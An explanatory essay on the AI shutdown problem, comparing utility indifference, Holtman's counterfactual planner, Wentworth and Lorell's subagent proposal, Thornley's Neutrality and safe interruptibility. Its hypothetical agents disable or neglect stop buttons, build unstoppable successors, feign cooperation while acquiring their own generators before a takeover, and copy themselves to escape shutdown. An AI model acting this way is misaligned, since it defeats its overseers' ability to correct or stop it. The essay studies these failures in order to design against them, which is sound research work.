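Armstrong proposed another design that depends on accurate forecasts, in *AI caught by a module that counterfactually doesn't exist*. An AI seems friendly, but its makers aren't sure it is. They choose something that a friendly AI would preserve without being told to and an unfriendly one probably wouldn't, such as working stock markets. Ordering the AI to preserve the markets would not help, because an unfriendly AI could do all the damage it intended and still create something that technically counted as a stock market.

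The makers instead add a module, M, which uses the AI's own ability to predict the future to work out whether the stock markets would survive if M didn't exist. If they wouldn't, M turns the AI off. An unfriendly AI that took M into account would protect the markets to avoid being turned off. The AI therefore has to plan as if M will have no effect, and Armstrong uses indifference to achieve this.

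A false belief could ruin this test. Suppose an unfriendly AI has an 80% chance of letting the markets collapse, and M predicts the outcome correctly 95% of the time. To make the AI believe that M will never turn it off, the makers delete every world in which M does so. The markets survive in most of the remaining worlds, so the AI's estimate of the chance of a collapse falls from 80% to about 17%. If M then relies on that estimate, it may let the AI pass.

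The makers could avoid this by putting a random device on M's off switch and making the AI certain that the device will block the signal. Whether the device works has nothing to do with the stock markets, so this false belief would not distort the AI's forecast of them. M can therefore tolerate a well-isolated false belief. With indifference, the makers don't need to isolate a false belief, and the AI can still predict what will happen if M turns it off.

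Armstrong would use M only as a final test. If the makers kept redesigning their AI until a version passed, they would be selecting for AIs that protect stock markets, and many unfriendly AIs would do that.

### Whether a zero probability does any harm

The commenter who saw no difference between false beliefs and changed preferences was right that an agent can start from a probability of zero without reaching contradictions. If A and B each hold in every world that the makers have not deleted, then A and B hold together in all of those worlds.

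Zero is also more stable than most false probabilities, because evidence cannot change it. The Arbital entry warns that fixing the chance of a button press at 0.25 might interfere with how an agent learns, since evidence would normally change that figure.

This stability weakens Armstrong's other reason for leaving beliefs alone, his fear that the AI would discover the tampering and undo it. An agent that reasons correctly from a probability of zero has no motive to undo it. In the explosives example, the agent expects 10 if it doesn't disarm the explosives. If it restored its original probabilities, it would stop to disarm them and get only 8. Learning who set the probability to zero, and why, gives it no reason to think that an explosion is possible.

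Armstrong's fear makes more sense if the AI also has a way to question its own starting assumptions, such as a rule to discard any belief it can trace to interference. People often reason this way, and an AI that examines and improves its own thinking might start to. Armstrong acknowledged that the altered probabilities might still be perfectly safe.

The commenter also argued that no real agent can follow the rules of probability exactly, whatever its starting beliefs. But small errors are more dangerous for the misinformed agent, because its good behavior depends on giving the device on the wire exactly zero chance of working. Suppose it instead gives a one-in-a-billion chance. Three independent reports that the device works, each from a source that is wrong once in 1,000 times, would raise this chance to about one half. Leaving the explosives alone would then be worth only about 5 to the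 agent, and disarming them would still be worth 8, so it would disarm them. Given the same reports, the indifferent agent would leave the explosives alone, because its choice doesn't depend on how likely they are to go off.

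## Mistakes that an agent with true beliefs still makes

If the likelihood of a shutdown doesn't affect an agent's choices, the agent will also make plans that work only if the shutdown never comes. An indifferent agent carries out these plans even though it knows they will probably fail, whereas a misinformed agent expects them to succeed. Giving an agent true beliefs therefore does little to prevent the damage. Most remedies change the utility function further or limit what the agent may do.

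### Tasks that are dangerous to interrupt

Suppose an AI can fly a cargo aircraft to a distant depot. It values a delivery at 10, a crash at −1,000 and staying on the ground at 0. Its operators have said they will press the shutdown button during the flight. The device on the wire lets the signal through 99 times in 100, and if it does, the aircraft will crash because nobody else can land it. An unmodified AI that couldn't prevent the press would value taking off at 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 1,000, or about −990, so it would stay on the ground.

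The indifferent AI values a crash after a shutdown at −1,000 plus a compensation term of 1,010. So it values taking off at 10 and takes off, although it would say, if asked, that the aircraft will almost certainly crash.

The contributor to the 2011 discussion who raised the examples of aircraft and nuclear plants called this an untidy shutdown, because the explosives would stop the AI in the middle of whatever it was doing. Someone replied that this was still better than letting the AI take over, and the contributor agreed. Another participant said that an AI would probably spread parts of itself into people's phones and cars, so its operators would have to either overlook minor misconduct or disable a great deal of vital technology at once. If the AI also controlled an unstable reactor, the button would be too dangerous to press. An indifferent AI that never resists shutdown might therefore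 still make shutdown too damaging to carry out, through its ordinary work.

Armstrong agreed with this, and called indifference "nothing like a complete solution".

The AI's true beliefs can help its operators, even though they don't keep the aircraft on the ground. Before take-off, the operators could ask what would happen if the AI stopped halfway. The misinformed AI could not answer reliably, because it would have to reason from an event it considers impossible.

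If the AI carries out the shutdown itself, its makers can give it a shutdown goal that includes landing first. It would then try to land after someone pressed the button, but before that it would have no reason to carry spare fuel or stay within reach of a runway. Its makers could give it a reason by adding a penalty to its *normal* goal for every minute the aircraft could not land without the AI. The penalty applies whether or not anyone presses the button, so the compensation term doesn't cancel it. A simpler precaution is to keep the AI away from aircraft and reactors unless a person or another machine can take over immediately.

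### Failing to prepare

Bob makes a less dangerous version of the same mistake. He is walking to Tower Bridge but may have to go to St Paul's instead. He comes to a fork where he can go straight on or take a detour that passes closer to St Paul's. There is a 30% chance that Alice will press her button just after the fork.

| | Straight on | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to Tower Bridge | 20 | 21 |
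| Minutes to St Paul's | 30 | 20 |
| Average journey, with a 30% chance of a press | 23 | 20.7 |
| Change to Bob's reward if Alice presses | +£10 | −£1 |
| Minutes that Bob's reward reflects, press or no press | 20 | 21 |

The detour adds 1 minute if Alice doesn't press and saves 10 if she does, so it saves 2.3 minutes on average. It shortens the average journey whenever the chance of a press is above one in eleven. But Bob's reward after a press always matches what he would have earned by carrying on to the bridge, so the detour costs him £1 either way. He would refuse it even if he were 99% sure that Alice was about to press, leaving whoever is waiting for him at St Paul's to bear the delay.

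Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that runs a car factory, receives this kind of compensation and predicts the future perfectly. The agent makes 10 cars at each step. It gets 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button at the end of the sixth step. After that, it loses 2 points for each petrol car.

In one simulation, the agent could give up a step's production to double its later output of petrol cars. It did this in the sixth step and never used the improvement. In another, it could rebuild the assembly line in the third step to make 20 electric cars at a time. It declined because 20 electric cars earn the same as 10 petrol cars, so rebuilding would have gained it nothing before the press. After the press, it made 10 electric cars per step instead of 20. Holtman points out that the agent knew exactly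 when the press would come, but this did not affect its investments.

The designers of indifference intended this. According to the post *Indifference utility functions*, the compensation is only meant to make the AI pursue its first goal until the button is pressed. In his 2017 paper, Armstrong uses compensation to stop the concert robot from giving everyone a wristband in order to sell more drinks later.

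The formula treats Bob's detour and the extra wristbands alike, because both sacrifice something under the first goal to do better under the second. If the makers want only one of these kinds of preparation, they have to specify which.

In one of Holtman's simulations, the factory would lose its ability to make electric cars at the tenth step unless the agent gave up one car at the third step. The compensated agent refused, and soon after the button was pressed it could make nothing useful. Holtman then added a 10,000-point penalty to the agent's normal goal, which applied whenever its prospects under the second goal fell below a set minimum. With this penalty, the agent gave up the car.

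Bob's employers could do the same by deducting £20 whenever he is more than 25 minutes from St Paul's. He would then take the detour, even on evenings when Alice was certain not to press. If the deduction depended on how likely she was to press, he could reduce it by making a press less likely, so he would again have a reason to influence her. His employers therefore have to decide in advance how much preparation is worthwhile.

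A very large penalty causes other problems. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent required to stay ready for shutdown "at all costs" might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Holtman considered a similar penalty for any change to the agent's goal. With that penalty, the agent might build elaborate defences against giant meteorites, and someone could extort cars from it by threatening to alter its goal, even if the threat was not very believable.

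### Letting the button fail

Thornley requires a shutdown button to keep working and to stay within people's control. An indifferent agent has no reason to attack the button or to maintain it. If the warehouse button runs on a battery, and changing the battery takes as long as packing one crate, the agent expects to pack 99 crates if it changes the battery and 100 if it doesn't, so it lets the battery run down. Soares and colleagues would want an agent to repair a broken safety measure, or at least tell its programmers about it, but this agent won't spend time on either.

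Yudkowsky expects the agent to go beyond neglecting the button. In an online exchange with Holtman, he wrote that an agent which in effect gives a press zero probability will tend to "design the useless button out of itself". In Holtman's simulations, a 1% change in production was enough to determine whether the agent interfered with the button. The agent left the button alone when disabling it reduced production in that step by 1%, and had no preference when disabling it made no difference to production. When interfering with the button raised production by 1%, the agent either disabled it or pressed it, and had no preference between the two.

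True beliefs are somewhat useful here because the indifferent agent can tell the operators that the battery is dead if they ask whether a press would stop it. Even if the battery were new, the misinformed agent would answer that a press won't stop it. But the operators have to ask, or test the button themselves.

Designers could also choose a button that fails safely. In one design that Holtman describes, a remote centre keeps sending the agent signed messages that permit it to continue with its normal goal, and the agent treats a missing message as a button press. If the link breaks down through neglect, the agent stops. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption, or steal the key and build a fake centre, which would take resources away from its normal goal.

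A commenter on a post by Thornley wanted the agent to protect the causal link between bad outcomes and a shutdown, not just the button. If an agent hid its button and then noticed that everyone was unhappy and nobody could reach the button, the commenter thought the agent should press it itself. Indifference gives the agent no reason to do so. A utility function that gave it a reason would have to define a bad outcome, and people want a shutdown button largely because they don't trust themselves to write that definition.

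An agent might also provide too many off-switches. Suppose the warehouse agent could win goodwill worth two crates by giving an off-switch to each of its 1,000 customers. If each customer has a 1% chance of pressing it on the first day, there is a 99.996% chance that somebody will. A reader of Armstrong's 2010 post imagined an AI doing this because it didn't realise that anyone would press. The indifferent agent knows that somebody almost certainly will, but it still values the plan at 102 crates, so it hands out the off-switches.

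When a critic raised this problem in 2011, Armstrong suggested making the AI indifferent only to shutdown by a particular person or group. The critic replied that it would be hard to define the person, or what counted as that person shutting the AI down. Armstrong answered that neither definition was necessary, because the method makes the AI indifferent to a single quantum event in a single detonator. The agent still minds being stopped in any other way, so it would hand out only switches connected to that detonator. Its operators could keep control by requiring a password that the agent doesn't know.

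### Whether successors inherit the button

In 2011 one participant thought the hard part would be getting an AI to extend the shutdown mechanism to the other AIs it builds. Armstrong saw no difficulty, because an AI that doesn't mind being blown up has no reason to want its successors to mind.

A good argument supports his view if the successor is connected to the same device. Suppose the warehouse agent is designing its successor. A successor with the original utility function would spend ten crates' worth of time guarding the button. The indifferent agent regards this as a waste, so it values that successor at 90 crates and an indifferent one at 100.

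In his 2010 report, Armstrong had been more cautious. It felt evident to him that an indifferent AI would choose another indifferent utility function when it redesigned itself, but he wrote that this was "not automatically true". For example, another agent might have sworn to blow up indifferent AIs. The AI might also keep the adjustment but place a higher value on defecting when the signal never reaches the device. In a post from the same year, Armstrong noted that indifference is not stable under evolution, because indifferent AIs have weaknesses that other AIs lack.

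Yudkowsky's argument is about whether the successor has a shutdown button, so he and Armstrong could both be right. The successor might not mind being shut down, and there might also be no way to shut it down.

Soares and colleagues proved a result of this kind for their own compensated utility function. Their example is an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. The agent can make the machinery stop safely when someone presses the button, but this takes a little extra work. In the figures below, the extra work reduces the value the agent obtains by 1 unit.

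| | Machinery that stops | Machinery that keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Normal goal, if nobody presses | 100 | 101 |
| Shutdown goal, if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Compensation term | 100 | 1,000,101 |
| Total, if somebody presses | 100 | 101 |

The agent knows that the machinery would keep running after a button press, which is a disaster under its shutdown goal. But the worse the disaster, the larger the compensation term, so the agent leaves out the stop function to save 1 unit, and would do so to save any smaller amount.

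According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids this failure. But it makes the agent indifferent to only one specified event, which doesn't help if the successor has a separate shutdown device. If there were an even chance that people would use that device before the successor packed anything, the first agent would value a successor with the device at 50 crates and one without it at 100, so it would have a strong reason to leave the device out.

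Soares and colleagues think this problem is harder to fix than managing the news, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They also see a conflict between two of their requirements, because an agent can't both pursue its normal goal exactly as before and give up some of it to keep its successors under control. It isn't clear how much the agent should give up.

Armstrong's suggestion of a small bias towards the second goal would help with the machinery. If the agent counted even 1% of the disaster, it would lose 10,000 units after a press, which would outweigh the 1 unit saved unless a press was extremely unlikely. But the agent would no longer be fully indifferent to the press. When Holtman cut the compensation to 90%, the simulated agent built a helper that it could stop, but also made some effort to delay the press.

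The operators could avoid this compromise by forbidding the agent to create other agents, but they would need a definition of "agent" that it could not get around. Holtman suggests that society could instead make sure that components with a built-in stop function are always the cheapest to buy. An indifferent agent would then include a stop button to save even a trivial sum, which is the same reason it would otherwise remove one.

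### Shutdown routes that the adjustment leaves out

An agent that is indifferent to its explosives still minds every other way of being stopped. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 10 and permanent cooperation at 5. Its explosives have the usual adjustment, but its operators can also cut off its power, which the adjustment doesn't cover. The AI compares three plans:

- *Defect now.* There is a 70% chance that the operators will cut the power in time, so the plan is worth 3.
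- *Cooperate permanently.* This is worth 5.
- *Seem cooperative while it acquires its own generators, then defect.* The delay costs 1 and reduces the chance of a successful power cut to 10%, so the plan is worth 8.

The AI chooses to wait. It does nothing to disarm the explosives, but its operators see a cooperative machine and have no reason to set them off. The reader who raised this objection in 2010 thought the AI would also allow for the possibility of buttons it hadn't been told about.

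If the adjustment also covered the power supply, defecting immediately would be worth 10 and waiting would be worth 9. The AI would defect openly, and its operators could stop it by either method. But the threat of a power cut would no longer give it a reason to behave.

Armstrong acknowledged this drawback in 2011, writing that indifference removes the explosives as a threat and keeps them only as a safeguard. To restore the threat, he proposed a second set of explosives that the AI was *not* indifferent to, with as little connection as possible between the two sets.

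In the example, a second set with a 70% chance of stopping an open takeover would make defecting now worth 3 to the AI, so it would prefer to cooperate. But it would also have the same reason to hide its plans as it had with the power station. If secretly disarming the second set reduced its payoff by 2, disarming it and then defecting would be worth 8. The first set would still work, but the operators would use it only if they noticed what was happening. The arrangement is therefore safest if the AI can't tamper with the second set without alerting the people who control the first.

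More accurate beliefs would not solve this problem, and might make the AI better at judging when it was safe to defect. Its makers can extend the adjustment to other shutdown methods, but only those they have thought of and can define.

Even then, the AI might make a shutdown useless without meaning to. The critic who asked about handing out buttons thought an indifferent AI was highly likely to copy itself onto the internet to use the computing power there. The explosives would then destroy only one of many copies. The AI would not have made the copies to escape, so removing that motive would not prevent them. Its operators would have to restrict its access to other computers.

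## Designs that plan on a deliberately false model

Engineers have options besides changing everything an agent believes about its shutdown or changing what it wants. They can let the agent learn from the real world but have it choose its actions using a model that is wrong in one respect. They can also build an agent that correctly estimates the chance of a shutdown but never uses the estimate. It is harder to say what these agents believe than what the indifferent and misinformed agents believe.

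### Holtman's planner

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an agent with two diagrams. One shows the *learning world*, which is the real situation, including the agent's own hardware and its stop button. The other shows the *planning world*, an imaginary situation that the agent constructs in order to decide what to do. At each step, a warehouse agent of this kind would do the following:

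1. It records what it observed, what it did and what happened next.
2. It uses its records to predict how the warehouse will respond to each possible action.
3. It constructs a planning world from these predictions, starting from the real warehouse's current state. People in the planning world can press the stop button, but the agent keeps running if they do.
4. It finds the action that leads to the most crates in the planning world.
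5. It performs that action in the real warehouse, unless someone has pressed the real button. In that case it does nothing from then on.

If the agent thinks there is an even chance that the button will be pressed, the model it plans with gives a press the same probability. But in that model a press has no effect, so the agent expects to pack 100 crates either way and won't spend ten crates' worth of time guarding the button. This is one of the four false beliefs that an indifferent agent's choices can resemble.

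Experience doesn't correct the error, because the agent records the actions it actually performs. After a press, it does nothing and no crates move, which is what it predicts will happen when it does nothing. Even a hundred shutdowns and restarts wouldn't contradict those predictions, whereas a misinformed agent would have to explain away every shutdown.

The people in the planning world are a bigger problem. The agent learns how they behave from real people, who trust their button to work. Suppose it considers threatening people to make them help it produce paperclips. It may predict that they will resist as long as they can reach the button, so it has a reason to block their access first, even though the button does nothing in its plans. Holtman advises the people overseeing the agent to watch for this and press the real button in time. If the agent predicts that they would always press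 it before it could block them, it has no reason to try.

People in the false model the agent plans with may also react badly when their controls fail, which is the stuck-button problem Taylor described. In Holtman's simulations of a related agent, people physically attacked the agent.

The planning world is wrong only about the agent's own hardware. If the agent considers building a second machine with a stop button, it can correctly predict that pressing the button would stop that machine and leave it with fewer crates, so it has a reason to leave the button out. Holtman expects this, and says the general problem of stopping every agent that the first one might build is unsolved.

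"False belief" describes this planner better than it describes Armstrong's agent, because the planner's only estimate of what a press would do to it comes from its false planning world. Armstrong's agent has the right estimate and can use it to answer questions. If the dispatcher asked the planner how many crates to expect, and it answered from its planning world, it would say 100, as the misinformed agent does. The engineers could use the planner's accurate records to build a separate forecaster that allows for the stop rule.

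### Describing the planner as rational

Holtman distinguishes the agent in the planning world, which tries to maximise crates, from the agent in the real world, which does not. In Holtman's view, we confuse the two if we expect a sufficiently intelligent planner to notice that its stop button limits how many crates it can pack, and to remove the button. We can describe the real-world agent as having a different reward function, which gives it one point whenever it does what its program prescribes and none otherwise. On this description, the agent could have entirely true beliefs and still be perfectly rational when it leaves its button alone.

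The description can't settle what the agent believes, because any machine that follows its program would fully satisfy it, including the misinformed agent. Holtman acknowledges that the same method can make any behavior count as rational.

Holtman's more informative comparison involves an agent whose reward function people can replace through an input terminal. The agent could make 10 paperclips, or use the time to type in a new reward function that gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points per step. An agent that planned with an accurate model would take over the terminal, and would fight people for it even with a 1% chance of winning. Holtman's planner makes the paperclips because it assumes that its current reward function will apply throughout its plan, whatever anyone types.

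Holtman had previously designed an agent for the same task with a compensation term in its reward function, following Armstrong. He reports that the two designs behave identically. This is a stronger result than the first redescription, because the earlier agent is a specific design that engineers could build. He prefers the planner because people can see from its diagram why it has no reason to interfere with the terminal, while the earlier design needed dense proofs to show this.

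The compensated agent also has to model a world in which nobody changes its goal, to calculate what it would have earned there. It uses the result to adjust a reward and can still forecast what will really happen, whereas the planner uses its imaginary world as its only forecast. The two agents can therefore make the same choices but give the dispatcher different answers about what will happen.

### Whether a more capable mind would recover the truth

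Yudkowsky doubts that engineers can keep an agent from acting on something true. In his exchange with Holtman, he wrote that anyone can build an AI that believes 2 + 2 = 5 by relaxing the rules of arithmetic. But he strongly suspected that if they built a simple AI this way and then made it much more intelligent, it would come to know that the answer is 4, or start acting in important ways as if it did. This matters because developers have to train an AI while it is too weak to kill them, then rely on what it learned once it is far more capable.

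He wrote this about utility indifference, but the objection applies most directly to a planner with a false model, because such a planner has a particular fact to discover. Holtman answered that his planner's mistake is much narrower than a mistake in arithmetic, since it concerns only a few parts of the agent's own hardware. Another participant thought the design would work only until the agent examined itself, and that it would then remove the device or build a copy of itself with a correct model.

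Holtman agreed that an agent could learn about itself. A second learning system could predict the agent's behavior from its records of what it did in each situation. But the agent's designers decide whether it uses those predictions in planning, and in Holtman's designs it never does.

This is a good answer for an agent whose design stays fixed. Suppose the agent learned everything about its stop rule but still chose its actions using a model of a world without one. In that model, removing the real device would gain the agent no crates, so it would have no motive to do so. Knowing about the device is dangerous only if the agent uses that knowledge to plan.

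*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes one way the stop rule could enter the planning world. The agent might read about its own processor on the internet and include it in its predictions of the environment. It might then predict that this modelled processor, rather than the action it is considering, moves its robot arms. Both explanations would fit its records, because the agent has always performed the actions its processor produced. If the modelled processor included the stop rule, the planning world would include it too. Holtman expects that trying random actions and preferring simpler explanations will usually prevent this.

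Yudkowsky's objection is stronger if engineers can't control which knowledge an agent uses. He offered only a suspicion about how intelligence develops. Holtman thought it possible, though unlikely, that every known method would fail with some future kind of machine learning.

### Whether Holtman's agent builds unstoppable successors

Soares and colleagues used a building-site example to show that a compensated agent may leave the stop function out of the machinery it programs. Holtman attributes part of this result to their model, which places the agent's utility function outside the world. Nothing can damage it there, so the agent has no reason to protect it. In Holtman's simulated car factory, the reward function is part of the world, and the agent can change it.

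His compensation term adds what the agent would have earned by pursuing its normal goal and subtracts what an agent *with its second goal intact* would earn after people press the button. Suppose they press it with ten steps left. Making petrol cars would have earned 200 points, and making electric cars will earn 100, so the compensation is 100 and the total is 200.

If the agent had altered its second goal so that it would carry on making petrol cars, the original second goal would take away 2 points for each petrol car, a loss of 200. The compensation would still be 100, because it is calculated as if the goal were intact, so the total would be −100. Altering the goal therefore lowers the agent's total by 300 points, but only if someone presses the button.

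In one simulation, the agent could raise the reward for making petrol cars after the button press from its initial value of −2. It was indifferent to raising this reward to 0.5, because it would still make electric cars, which earn 1, but it refused to raise it to 1 or more. Holtman explains that the agent has a reason to protect its second goal as long as there is any chance of a press.

Here the agent's choices do reveal something about its beliefs. An agent certain that nobody would press the button would alter its second goal for a trivial gain, because it would never expect to use that goal. Holtman writes that it is "not completely accurate" to say his agent believes the button will never be pressed. The agent's calculations contain an exact prediction of when the press will come, and in some cases that prediction affects what the agent does.

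The protection is limited. In another simulation, a magical cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it gives up its compensation term. The agent turns down four cars but accepts six, and then lobbies to delay the button press. When Holtman added a 10,000-point penalty for changing the reward function, the agent still accepted, but only when offered 5,006 cars.

The researcher John Wentworth spent about an hour on Holtman's paper and concluded that the design basically didn't work. He argued that until someone presses the shutdown button, the compensation cancels everything to do with the second goal, so the agent acts as if it had only the first and has no reason to make its successors possible to shut down. He suspected that Holtman's proof contained an error but hadn't found it. He also complained that the paper used many time steps when two might have been enough, which made mistakes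 harder to see.

Another commenter defended Holtman by pointing to a simulation in which the agent can create successors that resist shutdown but doesn't. The commenter offered to program any counterexample Wentworth could specify. But the commenter also said the agent is indifferent between stoppable and unstoppable subagents.

The compensation term suggests that both of them were partly right. It doesn't compensate the agent for damage to its own second goal, so Wentworth was wrong that everything involving that goal cancels. But the agent calculates both parts of the term in a world that includes any separate machine, so the compensation covers damage the machine does, as it did on the building site. With this term alone, the agent keeps its own second goal intact but has no reason to make its machines obey the button. This fits Holtman's later statement that the problem of stopping subagents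 is unsolved.

### Two subagents with opposite assumptions

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and David Lorell try to solve the successor problem by making the shutdown goal affect the agent's actions before anyone presses the button. They divide the agent into two subagents. One pursues the normal goal and plans as if something outside the world will keep the button up. The other pursues the shutdown goal and plans as if something outside the world will push it down. If the two don't agree on an action, the agent takes a default one, such as doing nothing.

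Each subagent is willing to promise the other full control if its own assumption turns out to be wrong, because it doesn't expect to need what it gives up. Once the button's position is known, the subagent that assumed correctly takes over. The agent therefore shuts down if the button is pressed and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

Until then, the veto protects the option of shutting down. On the building site, machinery that keeps running was worth 101 to the normal goal, and machinery that stops 100. The first subagent would choose the machinery that keeps running, but the second expects a button press and a loss of a million, so it vetoes that choice. They can agree on the machinery that stops, provided that the second subagent prefers it to the default action of doing nothing. If the second subagent prefers none of the options to the default, it can veto them all, and the agent will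 never do any work.

Neither subagent has a reason to protect the button itself. The second would not object if the first removed the button, because it assumes the button will be pressed anyway. Wentworth confirmed this when a reader asked.

Taylor objected to both this proposal and the earlier design that used do() because the agent will accept losing bets. Both subagents treat the button's position as unrelated to whether a person is pressing it. Suppose their bargaining leaves the agent trading as if the button had a 0.1 probability of going down. A visitor sees an engineer reaching for the button, which makes the real probability 0.99. The visitor offers the agent 0.2 crates in exchange for a promise to hand over one crate if the button goes down. The agent values the promise at 0.1 crates, so it accepts and loses 0.79 crates on average.

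The proposed repair was to add a third subagent that uses the accurate model and cares only about making money from the bets inside the agent. Whenever an engineer reached for the button, this subagent would bet that it would be pressed, which would correct the agent's odds. But this might again give the agent a reason to influence the button, and the reply that proposed the repair contained no good argument either way.

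A further objection was that each subagent must be very mistaken about the chance of a shutdown. It might be hard to make subagents so mistaken, and the mistake might spread to their other beliefs. The problem grows if people can press the button at any time, because the proposal then needs one subagent for each possible time of the first press, and one for no press at all. With 24 possible times, there would be 25 subagents, and at least 24 of them would be planning for the wrong event.

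Wentworth agreed with this objection. But when someone else asked how a subagent could reason in a world that contradicted what it knew, the reply was that do() is part of the planning procedure. An agent that uses causal decision theory compares actions by imagining each one as set from outside, and it can do this without believing that its actions have no causes. Similarly, a subagent could imagine the button held up while knowing that people control it. According to the same reply, it wasn't yet clear how the whole explanation applied to this design.

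The answer works if both subagents share one accurate model and change a copy of it when they evaluate a plan. The false assumption then exists only in the copies, and the agent can use the original to answer the dispatcher. "False belief" would be the wrong description, although the bets would still lose. The objection would be right if engineers instead built two separate minds and convinced each of a different future. The proposal's formulas fit the shared-model reading better, because they apply do() to the button when calculating each subagent's expected utility.

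Even on that reading, the proposal depends on the subagents keeping their bargain. One reader expected them to try to kill each other before the shutdown button was pressed, to get rid of the veto. Wentworth and Lorell assume the subagents can make binding contracts, and list the risk of one escaping the arrangement as an open problem.

### Agents that ignore how long they will run

Thornley's design doesn't use imaginary worlds. His agents prefer one outcome to another only when shutdown comes at the same time in both. When they must choose directly between a longer and a shorter run before shutdown, they choose at random, no matter how much better one of them is made. Real choices rarely take this form, because almost any action leaves some chance of a run of any length. For example, disabling the shutdown button makes a longer run more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

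To cover these cases, Thornley adds the condition that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. For example, someone who likes all the flavours in an ice cream shop equally would not bribe the seller to bias a wheel that picks one. Together, the conditions imply what he calls *Neutrality*. Suppose two options, X and Y, could both lead to the same set of lengths. If the agent likes X at least as much as Y given each of those lengths, and prefers X given at least one of them, it always chooses X.

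He illustrates this with an agent that makes paperclips:

| | Chance of shutdown after one step | Paperclips if so | Paperclips if shutdown comes after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary paperclip maximiser resists shutdown. A neutral agent allows it, because for any given length of time the agent runs, allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting would. The agent knows that resisting would probably let it run for longer, but it doesn't take this into account when choosing.

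Neutrality doesn't settle the choice when each option is better for a different length. Suppose one investment earns $1 immediately and another earns $3 a step later, if the agent is still running. Thornley derives *Neutrality+* from Neutrality and some further conditions, including transitive preferences. Under Neutrality+, the agent adds up the utility it expects given each length, without multiplying by the chance of that length, and chooses the option with the highest total. The quick investment scores 1 + 1 and the slow one 0 + 3, so the agent chooses the slow one.

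The agent's makers can give some lengths more weight by scaling the utilities, and so make it act as if shutdown had any probabilities they like. But the agent will always act as if it couldn't change those probabilities. In a footnote, Thornley stresses that this describes only the agent's behavior, and that it can have accurate beliefs about how its actions affect shutdown. He counts this as an advantage over designs that need a false belief. Such a belief might be hard to instil, the agent might discover that it is false, or it might distort the agent's other beliefs. For example, an agent certain that it could not be shut down might invent new laws of physics to explain why.

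The agent ignores only the probabilities of different shutdown times. In another of Thornley's examples, a robot can cross a busy road at once or wait. If it crosses at once, it has an even chance of earning 4 or being hit by a car and earning nothing. If it waits, it earns 3 for certain. The shutdown signal comes at the same time in every case, so the robot uses the real chance of an accident and waits.

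An agent that ignores the probability of early shutdown can still be reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step. Stealing raises the chance of an early shutdown from 1% to 99%, which cuts its expected earnings from about $100 to $3. The agent steals anyway, because stealing gets it an extra dollar whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley answers that people can then shut it down and retrain it to care about the law.

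The agent still takes account of some things that are correlated with shutdown times. It conditions on each length to work out what it expects given that length, so it can manage the news. In Thornley's example, a coin toss decides whether an agent can earn an extra $3 late in its run. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the coin lands favourably. A late shutdown then coincides with a favourable toss more often, which raises the agent's expected earnings given a late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33. Its earnings given an early shutdown stay at $2, so it builds the robot if doing so is free.

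Thornley calls this a downside but expects it to cause little trouble. The agent has to commit itself before the toss, because it would not pay to resist afterwards. If the robot costs $1, the agent loses that dollar under both lengths, so it doesn't build the robot. On his figures, any cost above about 42 cents is enough to deter it. A cheaper commitment would probably be obvious, since the agent won't pay extra to hide it from people who might shut it down. These replies depend on what commitments cost in practice, so they make the problem less likely but don't remove its cause.

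The agent's bets would be as poor a guide to its beliefs as the indifferent agent's. Suppose it gives equal weight to being shut down and carrying on, and the visitor offers it a bet that wins one crate if the signal fails and loses 1,000 if the signal gets through. The agent would refuse even if it knew that the chance of a shutdown was one in a million, because it would evaluate the bet using the weights its makers chose.

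Thornley thinks those weights give his agents another advantage over Armstrong's and Holtman's. Armstrong's and Holtman's agents will make long-term investments even when they are almost certain to be shut down first. The makers of Thornley's agent could give early shutdown a weight of 0.9, so that the agent values the quick investment at 1 and the slow one at 0.3. But they have to choose the weight in advance. If they weight both lengths equally and the real chance of an early shutdown later rises to 99%, the agent will know this and still choose the slow investment.

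## Applying the distinction to trained systems

Armstrong and Holtman both assume that engineers can write down what an agent predicts separately from what it wants. Most current AI systems are trained instead. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody labels any of them "probability of shutdown" or "utility". To find out whether such a system is indifferent or misinformed, engineers have to look at what its training rewarded and recorded, and sometimes neither description fits.

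### Two learners and an interrupted robot

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry a box in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it does, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Its owners want it to go outside, but the trips earn only 0.5 on average, so a robot that learns from its results may stay in. Orseau and Armstrong want it to act "as if it would never be interrupted again".

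Whether it does so depends on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table with a value for each action in each situation. After every action, they move its value part of the way towards

reward received + γ × value of the next step,

where γ is a discount on later rewards, which we can ignore here. For the value of the next step, Q-learning uses the highest value in the table for any action the agent could take next. Sarsa uses the value of the action that the agent actually performs next.

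On a rainy trip, this happens:

1. The robot goes outside. This earns nothing in itself, so its value depends on the next step.
2. The table gives carrying a box a value of 1 and stopping a value of 0.
3. The operator makes the robot stop. To the learning algorithm, this looks as if the robot had decided to stop.
4. The Q-learner moves the value of going outside towards 1, because carrying a box was the best action available. Sarsa moves it towards 0, because the robot stopped.

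After many trips, the Q-learner values going outside at 1 and the Sarsa learner values it at 0.5. Both value sorting at 0.6, so the Q-learner goes out and the Sarsa learner stays in. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa. After an interruption, their *Safe Sarsa* updates its table using an action drawn from the robot's own policy (its rule for choosing actions) instead of the action the operator imposed. Safe Sarsa then also values going outside at 1.

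Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's records is also likely to introduce a bias. Only the dry trips would remain, so the robot would learn as if it never rained and might leave cardboard boxes in the yard. The agent that built a mechanical arm to press its own button made the same mistake.

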